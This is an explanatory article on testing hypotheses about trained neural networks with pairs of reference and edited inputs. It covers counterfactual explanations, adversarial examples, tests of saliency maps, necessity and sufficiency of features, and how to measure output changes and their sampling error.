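# Testing hypotheses about trained neural networks with pairs of inputs

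## What does it mean to state a hypothesis about a network as a pair of inputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. After training, the network is a fixed rule that takes an input (the figures on a loan application, the pixels of a photograph, a passage of text) and returns an output (a credit score, a label, a probability for each possible next word). Engineers, auditors and scientists often want to know which features of the input the output depends on. They can find out by running the network on an input, changing something in it, running the network again and comparing the outputs. A hypothesis about the network can take the same form, with a starting input, a change to that input, and the difference the change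 makes to the output.

Social scientists use this design on people. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) gives the example of a hiring study in which Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent faculty identical applications for a laboratory manager's job under the name John or Jennifer. Faculty were more likely to favour John. Such a study normally has to compare groups, because a professor who has just rated John's application cannot judge the same one from Jennifer without being influenced by the first rating.

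### Running the network again

An experimenter can copy an input, edit the copy and run the same weights on both, and nothing carries over from one run to the other. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that this makes the causes of a computer's decision easier to establish than the causes of a natural event. Anyone with access to the network can change the input and observe the result instead of having to infer it.

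Reading a network's weights is a poor substitute for experimenting on its inputs. *Neural Nets Tell Why* (Klimasauskas, 1991), an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, contrasts neural networks, which store numbers, with the expert systems of the time, which stored their knowledge as rules and could list the rules behind a conclusion. Even the toy network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was trained on three facts about each law student, had 941 weights by the paper's count. The individual weights also have no meaning of their own. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. An experiment on inputs avoids these problems because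 it only requires running the network.

Some systems, including language models, usually choose their output partly by chance, so one run of each input is too few and the experimenter has to compare averages or rates over repeated runs. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) presents a search method designed to use few runs, because methods that need many become costly and impractical when access to the model is limited.

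### The parts of a pair

The experiment starts from an unmodified input, the *reference input*, written x. An *edit* turns it into the *perturbed input*, written x′; "perturbation" is another word for the edit. From the network's output the experimenter reads a single number, the *output measure*, written m. It might be the probability of a class, or the rate at which a model refuses a request over repeated runs, or a logit, which is the raw score that a network converts into a probability. The *effect size* is the change in that number:

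effect size = m(x′) − m(x)

A *pair* is a reference input and a perturbed input, together with the measured effect. The sign of the effect shows whether the edit raised or lowered the output. The *perturbation size*, written d(x, x′), is the distance between the two inputs under a stated measure. Readers need it to tell whether a large effect came from a small edit or from replacing the whole input.

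The hypothesis must name the output measure because an edit can change one measure without changing another. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress the difference between a model's prediction and the decision a company bases on it. An edit may change an applicant's estimated risk a lot and still leave it on the same side of the bank's cut-off.

### One pair, worked through

Take a scorer with three numerical inputs, a, b and c, and this rule:

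logit = 2a − b + 0.5c

The scorer converts the logit into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), which approaches 1 as the logit grows. Suppose the reference input is (0.5, 1, 0). Its logit is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so its probability is 0.50. Raising only a, by 0.5, gives the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), with a logit of 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and a probability of 0.73. The effect size is 1 if the output measure is the logit and 0.23 if it is the probability. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, the perturbation size is 0.5.

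An observer who cannot see the rule learns from this that the scorer uses a, because only a differed between the two runs. The observer also learns how much this particular change in a, from this starting point, changed the score.

The pair does not show that b and c have no effect on the logit. Lowering b by 1 from the same reference also brings the logit to 1, and so does raising c by 2. Nor does the pair establish the effect of the same step in a from other starting points. From (2, 1, 0), where the logit is 3 and the probability 0.95, the step again adds 1 to the logit but only about 0.03 to the probability. The pair also does not determine the scorer's formula. A rival scorer with logit 2ab − b + 0.5c gives 0 at the reference input and 1 at the perturbed input, exactly as the original does, so this pair cannot distinguish them. A new pair with b set to 0 in both inputs can, because raising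 a by 0.5 then leaves the rival's logit unchanged but still adds 1 to the original's.

### The fact, the general claim and the claim about the world

Klimasauskas gave an example with more realistic inputs. His imagined network scores credit applications and denies credit below 0.5. One applicant scores 0.30. Raising the applicant's income by 10 per cent lifts the score to 0.60; cutting expenses by 10 per cent lifts it to 0.40; changing "rents" to "owns" moves it only to 0.31. People could take three different statements away from the income edit:

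- For this applicant, raising the stated income by 10 per cent moved the score from 0.30 to 0.60.
- For applicants to this bank, raising the stated income by 10 per cent raises the score by at least 0.1.
- People with higher incomes are more likely to repay their loans.

The statement about the single applicant is a recorded fact, so unless the record is wrong, later findings cannot make it false. The statement about the bank's applicants is a *general claim* that edits of a named kind change the output by a stated amount over a named population of inputs, so another pair can contradict it. The statement about repayment is about borrowers, not the network.

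A result recorded for one pair of inputs may not hold in general. Klimasauskas warned that the measured changes apply only to the current inputs, and that for another applicant the rent-or-own entry might matter most. As an example, he estimated his own willingness to buy software. At a price of $500, a 10 per cent change in price lowered his willingness by 0.05 if he wanted the package for learning, but raised it by 0.10 if he wanted it for a real application, because he distrusted cheap tools. Someone who tested only the learning case would have recorded that pair correctly but drawn a false general conclusion about price, because the effect of the same edit depended on another input.

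No number of pairs from the network can establish a claim about the world on their own. Wachter and colleagues compare a network's output to a person's belief. If somebody trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, the trust would be gone without the star sign, but that is a fact about the believer and not about Capricorns. Their law-school network is a similar case. It predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. For five students, they searched for the smallest edit that would bring the prediction to the average. The edit changed both the exam score and race (to white) for the two Black students, and only the exam score for the three white students. Changing race adds to the size of the edit, so a search for the smallest edit would leave race alone unless changing it helped. This is good evidence that the network's predictions for the two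 Black students depend on race. It is not evidence that race itself determines how anybody does at law school, since networks trained on these data tend to pick up a bias against Black students. Wachter and colleagues also caution that race may still have been relevant to the predictions for the white students, even though their edits left it alone.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two purposes that people conflate here. In a *model audit*, the investigator distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms. In *scientific inference*, the investigator trusts the model enough to learn from it about the thing it models. An auditor may reasonably care how a network treats combinations of features that never occur, but a scientist needs more than the network's response. In the paper's worked example, a researcher wants to know what mathematics grade to expect from a Portuguese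 pupil, given the pupil's grade in the Portuguese language. She has a network that predicts the mathematics grade from everything on record about the pupil. Changing the language grade and holding the rest fixed would show only how the network responds. To answer her question, she has to average the network's predictions over the other attributes as they actually occur among pupils with that language grade, and then estimate how far the network may be from the best possible predictor. The estimate was fairly precise for language grades from 8 to 17 on a scale of 0 to 20 but imprecise outside that range, with most of the uncertainty coming from the network. Even the precise estimates describe an association, so they do not show that better language teaching would raise anyone's mathematics grade.

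### Correlated inputs and internal parts

The pupil example raises two questions that are easy to confuse: which inputs go together with a high output, and which inputs produce one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates them with a very small example. Suppose a function takes two inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and they always agree. Then x₂ predicts the output perfectly in the data, but changing x₂ alone never changes the output.

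Popular tools can make this mistake. Shapley values divide an output among the inputs according to how much each one adds as the inputs become known one after another. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. If the method fills in an unknown input with values that usually accompany the known ones, it credits x₂ with 0.25, half of the excess, although the function ignores x₂. If it draws the unknown input without regard to the known ones, it credits x₂ with 0. Janzing and colleagues defend the second version on causal grounds. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers someone feeds into the algorithm, and point out that the numbers can change while the object stays the same.

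In this example, the input (1, 0) shows that x₂ does nothing, but it never occurs in the data. A *plausible input* is one that could have come from the population on which the network is meant to work, and (1, 0) is not one. This does no harm here because the function is so simple. But a trained network may behave oddly on inputs unlike any it met in training, so the edit that best isolates a factor may also produce the least trustworthy output.

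What happens inside the network is a further question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such questions by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (for this very case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above. Their running example is a language model that refuses some requests. An observer may be able to predict refusal from a layer's activations, the numbers the model computes there on the way to its output, even if that layer plays no part in causing refusal. If replacing those activations makes the model refuse, the experiment shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does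 not show that this is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

A pair of inputs sits high on this ladder, but it tests only one edit to one input. If the network has no randomness, two runs are enough to establish what that edit would have done to that input, because both outputs are observed. The pair doesn't show where in the network the computation happens. Two networks that return the same output for every input yield the same pairs, even if they are built differently. For example, the scorer above could double a or add a to itself. Testing claims about a network's internals requires internal experiments, which raise other problems, such as working out what a part represents. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a case from image recognition in which a single unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. An edit to an input, by contrast,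 starts from something people can describe.

### Where the method comes from

Klimasauskas borrowed his technique, sensitivity analysis, from statistics. He raised each input in turn by a small amount, which he called the "dither", and recomputed the output, then lowered the input by a small amount and recomputed the output again. He divided the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input. In his demonstration network, the output changed most near the borders between answers. It hardly changed far from a border, and he suggested enlarging the dither there until the output changed noticeably.

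Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at the same construction in computer vision, with a different concern. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the network give x + r a chosen wrong label. They expected good classifiers to withstand tiny changes, but for every network and sample they tried, they found a barely visible change that altered the label. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. They called the altered inputs *adversarial examples*. Each forms a pair with its original in which the perturbation is so small that people see no relevant difference, but the effect on the network's output is very large.

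The explanatory use developed separately. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trace it to Martens and Provost, who in 2014 explained a document's classification by finding words whose removal would change it. Wachter and colleagues gave the idea its present name and a legal purpose in 2017. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have altered the prediction. They wanted to tell people why an automated system had turned them down without disclosing how the system works. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The philosophical background is chiefly David Lewis's analysis of "if it had been so" sentences, which considers the closest possible world in which the "if" part holds. In counterfactual explanations, "closest" became a distance between inputs.

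So three groups of researchers built the same object and named its parts independently.

| Part of the pair | Sensitivity analysis (1991) | Adversarial examples (2013) | Counterfactual explanations (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input | current set of inputs | input image, x | original data point |
| Edit | dither | perturbation, r | changed values of the variables |
| Perturbed input | no separate name | adversarial example, x + r | counterfactual, x′ |
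| Output measure | output of the network | assigned label | returned score |
| Perturbation size | amount of the change | distortion, or length of r | distance, d |

Both symbols and terms vary in meaning between papers. In Janzing and colleagues' paper, x′ stands for the baseline, the input from which the comparison starts, rather than the altered input. "Counterfactual" can mean the altered input, as it does for Shukla, or the sentence that describes the alteration.

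Some writers have concluded that the last two columns of the table differ only in vocabulary. Wachter and colleagues remarked that the smallest label-changing perturbation of an image is "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactuals and adversarial examples formally equivalent and say the difference is whether the change means anything to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, grants that a single optimisation problem yields both, but objects with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. One can still ask for the smallest change that would turn its "3" into a "9", and the resulting image will really look like a 9. That image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly.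 To call a perturbed input adversarial, one must know its correct label and find that the network got it wrong. A person has to supply the correct label, because it is not contained in the two outputs or the distance between the inputs.

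## What turns a suggestive pair into a testable claim?

In the three-input scorer, raising a by 0.5 moved the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. That result is a recorded fact, so it cannot fail a test, but it suggests that a also matters for other inputs. Those are usually the ones people care about, such as the next applicant's form. To test the suggestion, the experimenter must state it as a *falsifiable* claim, one that some possible result would show to be false.

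### What the claim has to specify

The bare pair lacks five things:

- The population of reference inputs. Without one, a defender can dismiss any failure as an untypical input.
- A rule for making the edit. "Raising a" could mean by 0.01 or by 5, with b and c held still or allowed to change as well.
- The predicted direction. If a rise and a fall both count as success, the claim is much harder to refute.
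- A threshold. Otherwise a movement in the fourth decimal place counts as an effect.
- The result that would count against the claim. One input that falls short refutes a claim about every input, but not a claim about the average, which needs a statistical test.

For the scorer, such a claim might be that raising a by 0.5 while leaving b and c unchanged raises the probability by at least 0.1 for every input with a, b and c between 0 and 1. A single input with a smaller rise refutes the claim.

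The original pair fits this claim, with a rise of 0.23, but the claim is false. The edit raises the probability at (1, 0, 1) by only 0.05, from 0.92 to 0.97. A narrower claim, limited to inputs where a starts between 0 and 0.5, is true. The smallest rise in that range is about 0.11, from (0.5, 0, 1). An observer who cannot see the formula would have to try many inputs to gain confidence in the narrower claim.

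The narrower claim also rules out the rival scorer described earlier, with logit 2ab − b + 0.5c. The original pair could not rule it out because the rival gave the same outputs on that pair. From (0.5, 0, 1), however, raising a doesn't change the rival's output, so the claim is false for the rival. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report findings this way, with their scope, their uncertainty and the alternative hypotheses that the evidence excludes.

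The timing of the threshold matters because an experimenter can weaken a claim after it fails. After the failure at (1, 0, 1), the scorer's investigator could say the claim was only ever that raising a raises the probability, which is true everywhere but much weaker. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of the internals of small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), fixed its numerical thresholds before the analysis to prevent this. It credits three of its most useful results to the practice, because a missed threshold was plainly a failure. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also use a threshold in *Would this change your answer?*, where they test claims that a particular prompt edit shifts the rate of a language model's behaviour by 30 percentage points or more.

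### Four versions of one hypothesis

Researchers often skip this work because the suggestion already looks convincing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, had come to rely on unchecked intuitions. They regard intuition as the source of good questions, but worry that it fails without warning in systems with very many dimensions. For example, most numbers drawn from a bell curve land near the centre, but nearly all points drawn from the equivalent distribution in a high-dimensional space land in a thin shell some distance from the centre.

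Leavitt and Morcos draw their main evidence from *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the network. When Adebayo and colleagues reset a network's weights, many saliency methods still produced almost the same map. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, often produced similar pictures. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything the network had learned. Leavitt and Morcos also cite an experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers.

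They show what a better hypothesis looks like by rewriting a poor one three times. The hypothesis is about *feature-selective neurons*, units that respond much more strongly to one feature, such as curves, than to others. The right-hand column below shows the same steps for Klimasauskas's imagined credit network.

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos on neurons | The same step for an edit to an input |
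|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function. | Income is fundamental to the network's decisions. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, the network will contain selective neurons. | If income is important, some applicant's score will change when the stated income changes. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons will lower accuracy. | If the network relies on income, raising the stated income by 10 per cent will raise the score. |
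| Strong | Disabling neurons selective for a feature will lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, silencing a combination will lower accuracy more. | For this bank's applicants, raising income by 10 per cent will raise the score by at least 0.1, even if expenses rise by the same sum. If the network relies on income minus expenses, raising both by the same sum will leave the score unchanged. |

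The very weak version can't fail because nobody can say what it would mean for selective neurons not to be the "foundation". The weak version makes a definite prediction, but a success would show little because some selective neurons might turn up by chance, and they might do nothing. The average version is causal. It replaces "important" with "necessary" and specifies an experiment and its expected result.

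The strong version adds a prediction about how the size of the effect varies, limits the test to the relevant inputs, and states a competing explanation with its own prediction. In the credit example, raising income also raises what is left after expenses, so the average version would pass under either explanation. Only the extra edit, which raises income and expenses together, can distinguish the two explanations.

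In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that methods which intervene on a network's internals come closer to this standard than pictures do. They argue that many still fall short because a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. Changing an internal feature may alter several behaviours at once, or work on one input but not on a similar one. Editing inputs has an advantage here because "stated income" is the same entry on every form, even if the effect of changing it varies between applicants.

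### Testing what saliency maps suggested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already tested some saliency maps this way, using agents that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how to disprove this.

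They recommend a template instead, in which each hypothesis names something on the screen that is salient, the representation the agent has therefore learned, and the behaviour that results. They wrote three hypotheses in this form and tested them with Toybox, a version of the games in which an experimenter can set the underlying state, such as the position of an object. Toybox then draws the edited screen by the game's own rules, whereas saliency methods usually blur or mask patches of the picture, which can produce screens that would never appear in the game.

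In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agent's saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested it had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. If the brightness reflected the tunnel, it should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

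Their other two hypotheses came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The experimenters froze the score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. These edits harmed the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, yet the score's brightness over time was nearly the same in every case. The agent's play depended on the display, but the map did not show which changes would do the most harm. The last hypothesis was that enemies grow brighter on the map as they approach because the agent has learned to spot nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had little relation to distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference to it.

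None of the three suggestions held up as stated. This does not mean that all 46 published claims are wrong, because Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by watching for striking or popular patterns and used only two games and one training method. The Breakout and enemy tests also measured the brightness of the map, so they are evidence against an interpretation of the map. Testing whether the agent aims at tunnels would require moving the tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball.

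### Claims about a subgroup

A claim that fails for the whole population may hold for part of it, as the claim about the scorer did for low values of a. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) presents an interactive tool for finding such a part. The user states a hypothesis as a rule about a subgroup, for example that the network predicts no diabetes for anyone under 30 with a body mass index (BMI) below 35. The other entries may take any value, so if the rule holds, no edit that keeps age and BMI within those limits will flip the prediction.

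DECE then tests the rule by searching for small edits to members of the subgroup that flip the network's prediction. To keep the results readable, it lets one feature at a time take any value and holds the others within the subgroup's limits. If every flipped example lies outside the subgroup, the search has not refuted the rule. A single flipped example inside the subgroup refutes it and suggests how to fix it. For example, if the network predicts diabetes for a 29-year-old smoker with a BMI of 30, the user can lower the BMI limit to 30 or restrict the rule to non-smokers.

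Cheng and colleagues work through a longer case with an imagined medical student and a real dataset of 768 women. Her first rule is that the network predicts no diabetes for patients under 40 with a glucose level below 100. The data contain 167 such patients, and the network labels all of them healthy, so a check against existing records would have confirmed the rule. But the search finds edited patient records inside the subgroup that the network labels diabetic. Many have a high BMI or a high score for hereditary risk, so she adds limits on both. Some of the remaining counterexamples have an unusually high number of pregnancies, so she limits that too. The last ones have a blood pressure of zero, probably because someone entered missing readings as zeros, so she sets a minimum of 40. The final rule covers 86 patients, and the search finds no counterexample to it.

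Each repair made the rule harder to refute but also made it apply to fewer people, and the final version covers 11 per cent of the dataset. Cheng and colleagues treat the search's failure to find a counterexample as support that extends to patients outside the data, but a search that relies on small steps from known patients can miss counterexamples. The student also shaped the rule around the failures she had seen, so a fair test would use *held-out pairs*, which played no part in forming the rule. The population also needs to be specified carefully, because the zero readings refute a rule about every input the network can accept but not a rule about living patients.

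### Necessary and sufficient features

The student's rule is that certain entries are enough to secure a healthy prediction. It leaves open whether they are required, and the network may well label a woman of 50 healthy too. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) distinguishes *necessary* from *sufficient* features by the edit that changes the decision: removing a necessary feature or introducing a sufficient one.

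A small model in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) shows why one pair of inputs cannot test both necessity and sufficiency. The model takes three features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. From (1, 1, 1), setting x₁ to 0 cuts the sum from 0.6 to 0.2 and flips the output, so x₁ is necessary there. From (0, 0, 0), setting x₁ to 1 raises the sum only to 0.4 and the output stays at 0, so x₁ is not sufficient. The first pair could not have shown this, because x₂ and x₃ were 1 in both of its inputs.

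The reverse can also happen. If a filter blocks any message containing "prize" or "winner", adding "prize" to a harmless message makes the filter block it, but deleting "prize" from a message that contains both words leaves it blocked.

Necessity and sufficiency also need different amounts of evidence. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that a feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing only that feature, to at least one other value, changes the output. One successful pair therefore establishes necessity for that input, but ruling it out means trying every value, which is easy for a yes-or-no feature and impossible for one with infinitely many values. A single failure refutes sufficiency, while proving it requires testing every combination of the other inputs. Few features of a real network would pass, so researchers relax the standard. *Sufficient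 and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if, when those features are fixed and the rest vary, the output stays on average within a stated tolerance of the original.

The strong hypothesis about neurons has a gap if we distinguish strictly between necessity and sufficiency. Leavitt and Morcos say that it separates the two, but both of its experiments silence activity, and elsewhere in the paper they point out that disabling neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient.

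Mothilal and colleagues used both tests to check SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for ranking features. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input. To test necessity, they let only a top-ranked feature change and counted how often a search could flip the prediction. To test sufficiency, they fixed that feature and let all the others change. On a German credit dataset, no top-three feature scored above 50 per cent for necessity, and sufficiency was close to zero. The features outside the top three could flip the prediction almost every time, but there were 17 of them, so the comparison is uneven. A high rank did not guarantee that changing the feature would change the prediction or that fixing it would preserve the prediction.

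The difference between necessity and sufficiency matters in hate-speech detection. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) use the example "I hate women". For a good classifier, the word "women" should be necessary for the hate-speech label, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, since merely mentioning women is harmless. They tested six classifiers by replacing words with text from a language model trained on inoffensive writing. They replaced the group's name, sometimes along with other words, to test necessity, and kept the name while replacing other words to test sufficiency.

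High sufficiency and low necessity went with different errors. In one classifier trained on hate-speech labels, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" only 0.29. That classifier wrongly flagged 78 per cent of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, but 2 per cent of those about women. The classifier with the lowest necessity scores, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", wrongly flagged 37 per cent of hostile remarks about objects such as cauliflower, while the one with the highest scores, 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none of them.

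A single importance score can hide such differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same importance in two of the classifiers, 0.39 in the first and 0.37 in the second. Balkır and colleagues measured the word's sufficiency as 0.82 in the first and 0.41 in the second. The first classifier wrongly flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and the second wrongly flagged 22 per cent.

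## How are the change in the output and the change in the input measured?

The first claim about the three-input scorer failed because raising a by 0.5 from (1, 0, 1) lifted the probability by only 0.05, less than the threshold of 0.1. But the same edit adds exactly 1 to the logit from every starting point. If the threshold had been a rise of 0.5 in the logit, the claim would have been true for every input. Readers therefore need to know how the experimenter measured both the change in the output and the size of the edit, because either choice can change whether the claim holds.

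### Logits, probabilities and labels

The same change in a logit can produce a large or small change in probability, because the curve that converts logits to probabilities is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Adding 1 to the logit raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the logit starts at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if it starts at 4.

The logit is usually better for working out how a network combines its inputs, because a given edit to the scorer changes the logit by the same amount whatever its starting value. The probability is usually better for judging consequences, though small changes near 0 or 1 can also matter. For example, when the probability rises from 0.982 to 0.993, the chance of the other outcome falls from 1.8 to 0.7 per cent. If the probabilities are accurate, that removes more than half of the errors.

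A label flip shows only that the output crossed a cut-off. In the table below, the network gives a positive label whenever the probability is at least 0.5.

| Logit before and after the edit | Change in logit | Change in probability | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.05 | yes |
| 0 to 1 | +1 | +0.23 | no |
| 4 to 5 | +1 | +0.01 | no |
| 4 to 1 | −3 | −0.25 | no |

The edit that moves the logit least is the only one that changes the label. A loan applicant may care only about whether the label changes. But a count of label changes is less useful for studying the network, because it depends heavily on how many inputs started near the cut-off.

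A network that chooses among many outputs has a logit for each, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. A rise in one logit is therefore hard to interpret alone, so experimenters often measure the difference between two logits, such as those for "yes" and "no".

There is also no standard threshold for calling a change in a prediction large or small, even though experimenters expect some edits to cause large changes and others very small ones. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists this among the open problems in explaining text generators.

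### Changes across a whole distribution

The probability of one answer can stay the same while the rest of the output changes. Suppose a model answers A or B with probability 0.5 each, and after an edit it answers A or C with probability 0.5 each. The probability of A has not changed, but half of the answers are now different.

A *divergence* between the two output distributions detects this. To calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the experimenter averages the two distributions, P and Q, to get a third, M. The distance from P to M is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over all possible outputs. The divergence is the mean of this distance and the distance from Q to M, calculated in the same way. It is 0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no output in common, and 0.5 in the example.

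Nobody can list the probability of every possible answer to a prompt, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Many differences between answers are also irrelevant. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" may have different probabilities but make the same recommendation.

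Their method samples the same number of answers to the original and the edited prompt. It converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between the original answers and the answers to the edited prompt. The effect size is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities. To test whether chance could explain the divergence, the experimenters repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two prompts and count how often the shuffled answers give one at least as large.

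A divergence calculated from samples is rarely zero, even if the edit does nothing, so it needs to be compared with the divergence that chance alone would produce. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act in some role. For GPT-4, "comedian" gave a divergence of 0.32, and shuffling the samples almost never produced one that large. "Doctor" gave 0.22, which was within the range of chance. "Medical practitioner" gave 0.25 for GPT-4, which was not statistically significant, but a slightly lower divergence of 0.24 for "nurse" was significant for the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

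A divergence has no sign, so it cannot test a claim that predicts a direction. A reader cannot tell from the figure of 0.32 whether the answers became funnier, shorter or less safe. To test a directional claim, the experimenter needs to count a named behaviour. The divergence also depends on the embedding, so a shift that one embedding misses may still exist. The method is most useful for checking whether an edit changed anything at all.

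An experimenter who tries many edits also needs a stricter significance level for each. If 20 edits have no effect and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5 per cent level gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25 per cent.

### Rates and their sampling error

Karvonen and colleagues measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour. They sample 30 responses to a prompt, and a second language model answers the same yes-or-no question about each one. The share of "yes" answers is the rate. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the two parameters a and b, the model did so in 1 of 30, an effect of −83 percentage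 points. They fix the question before they try any edits, so they measure every version of the prompt the same way.

Chance could not plausibly produce a difference that large, but it can easily produce a smaller one. If the true rates are p before the edit and p′ after it, and the experimenter samples n responses to each version, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + p′(1 − p′)/n )

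In practice, the experimenter puts the measured rates into the formula. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

Suppose a model refuses a request in 18 of 30 runs, and in 12 of 30 after an edit. The refusal rate has fallen by 20 points, from 60 to 40 per cent. The standard error of the fall is 12.6 points, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −5 to 45. The edit might have removed most of the refusals or slightly increased them. With 300 runs of each version and the same two rates, the standard error is 4 points and the interval runs from about 12 to 28. Ten times as many runs make the interval about a third as wide, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

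With about 47 runs of each version, the lower end of this interval would be just above zero. A planned experiment should use more runs than that, because if the true fall is 20 points, about half of all experiments of that size would measure a smaller fall and fail to distinguish it from zero.

The formula works badly for small samples with rates near 0 or 100 per cent. If a behaviour occurs in none of 30 runs before the edit and none of 30 runs after it, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the corresponding formula for a single rate on simulated data. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 observations, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. Their Bayesian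 method, which initially treats every rate as equally likely, gives an interval of roughly 0 to 11 per cent for a behaviour that never occurred in 30 runs.

The simple formula is adequate for the refusal example. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods*, a study of antibiotic trials, compared the formula with four alternatives. The simple formula gave the widest intervals when success rates were between 30 and 70 per cent and the narrowest when they were 81 per cent or higher. With more than 100 patients in each group, the methods differed very little.

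Karvonen and colleagues chose their cut-offs to allow for this noise. They label a claim of a 30-point change true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15, and they do not use results in between. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, a 50-point difference will appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons of 30 runs against 30. The lower cut-off is less reliable. For example, a fall from 18 to 14 out of 30 is only 13 points, but the confidence interval runs from −12 to 38, so the true fall could be more than 30. They also run each edit again and keep only the claims whose result recurs, about 90 per cent of them.

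They also exclude behaviours that occur in fewer than 30 per cent of responses, because noise affects these more. Under the 50-point rule, an edit that completely removes a behaviour with a rate of 30 per cent cannot count as a true claim, because it moves the rate by only 30 points.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses this procedure to produce training data, with 10 responses per prompt. For part of the data, it keeps only edits that changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 10. With so few responses, if a behaviour occurs 50 per cent of the time, an edit that has no effect will still appear to change that rate by 50 points or more about 4 per cent of the time. Some wrong labels may be acceptable in training data, but a conclusion about a single prompt would need more responses.

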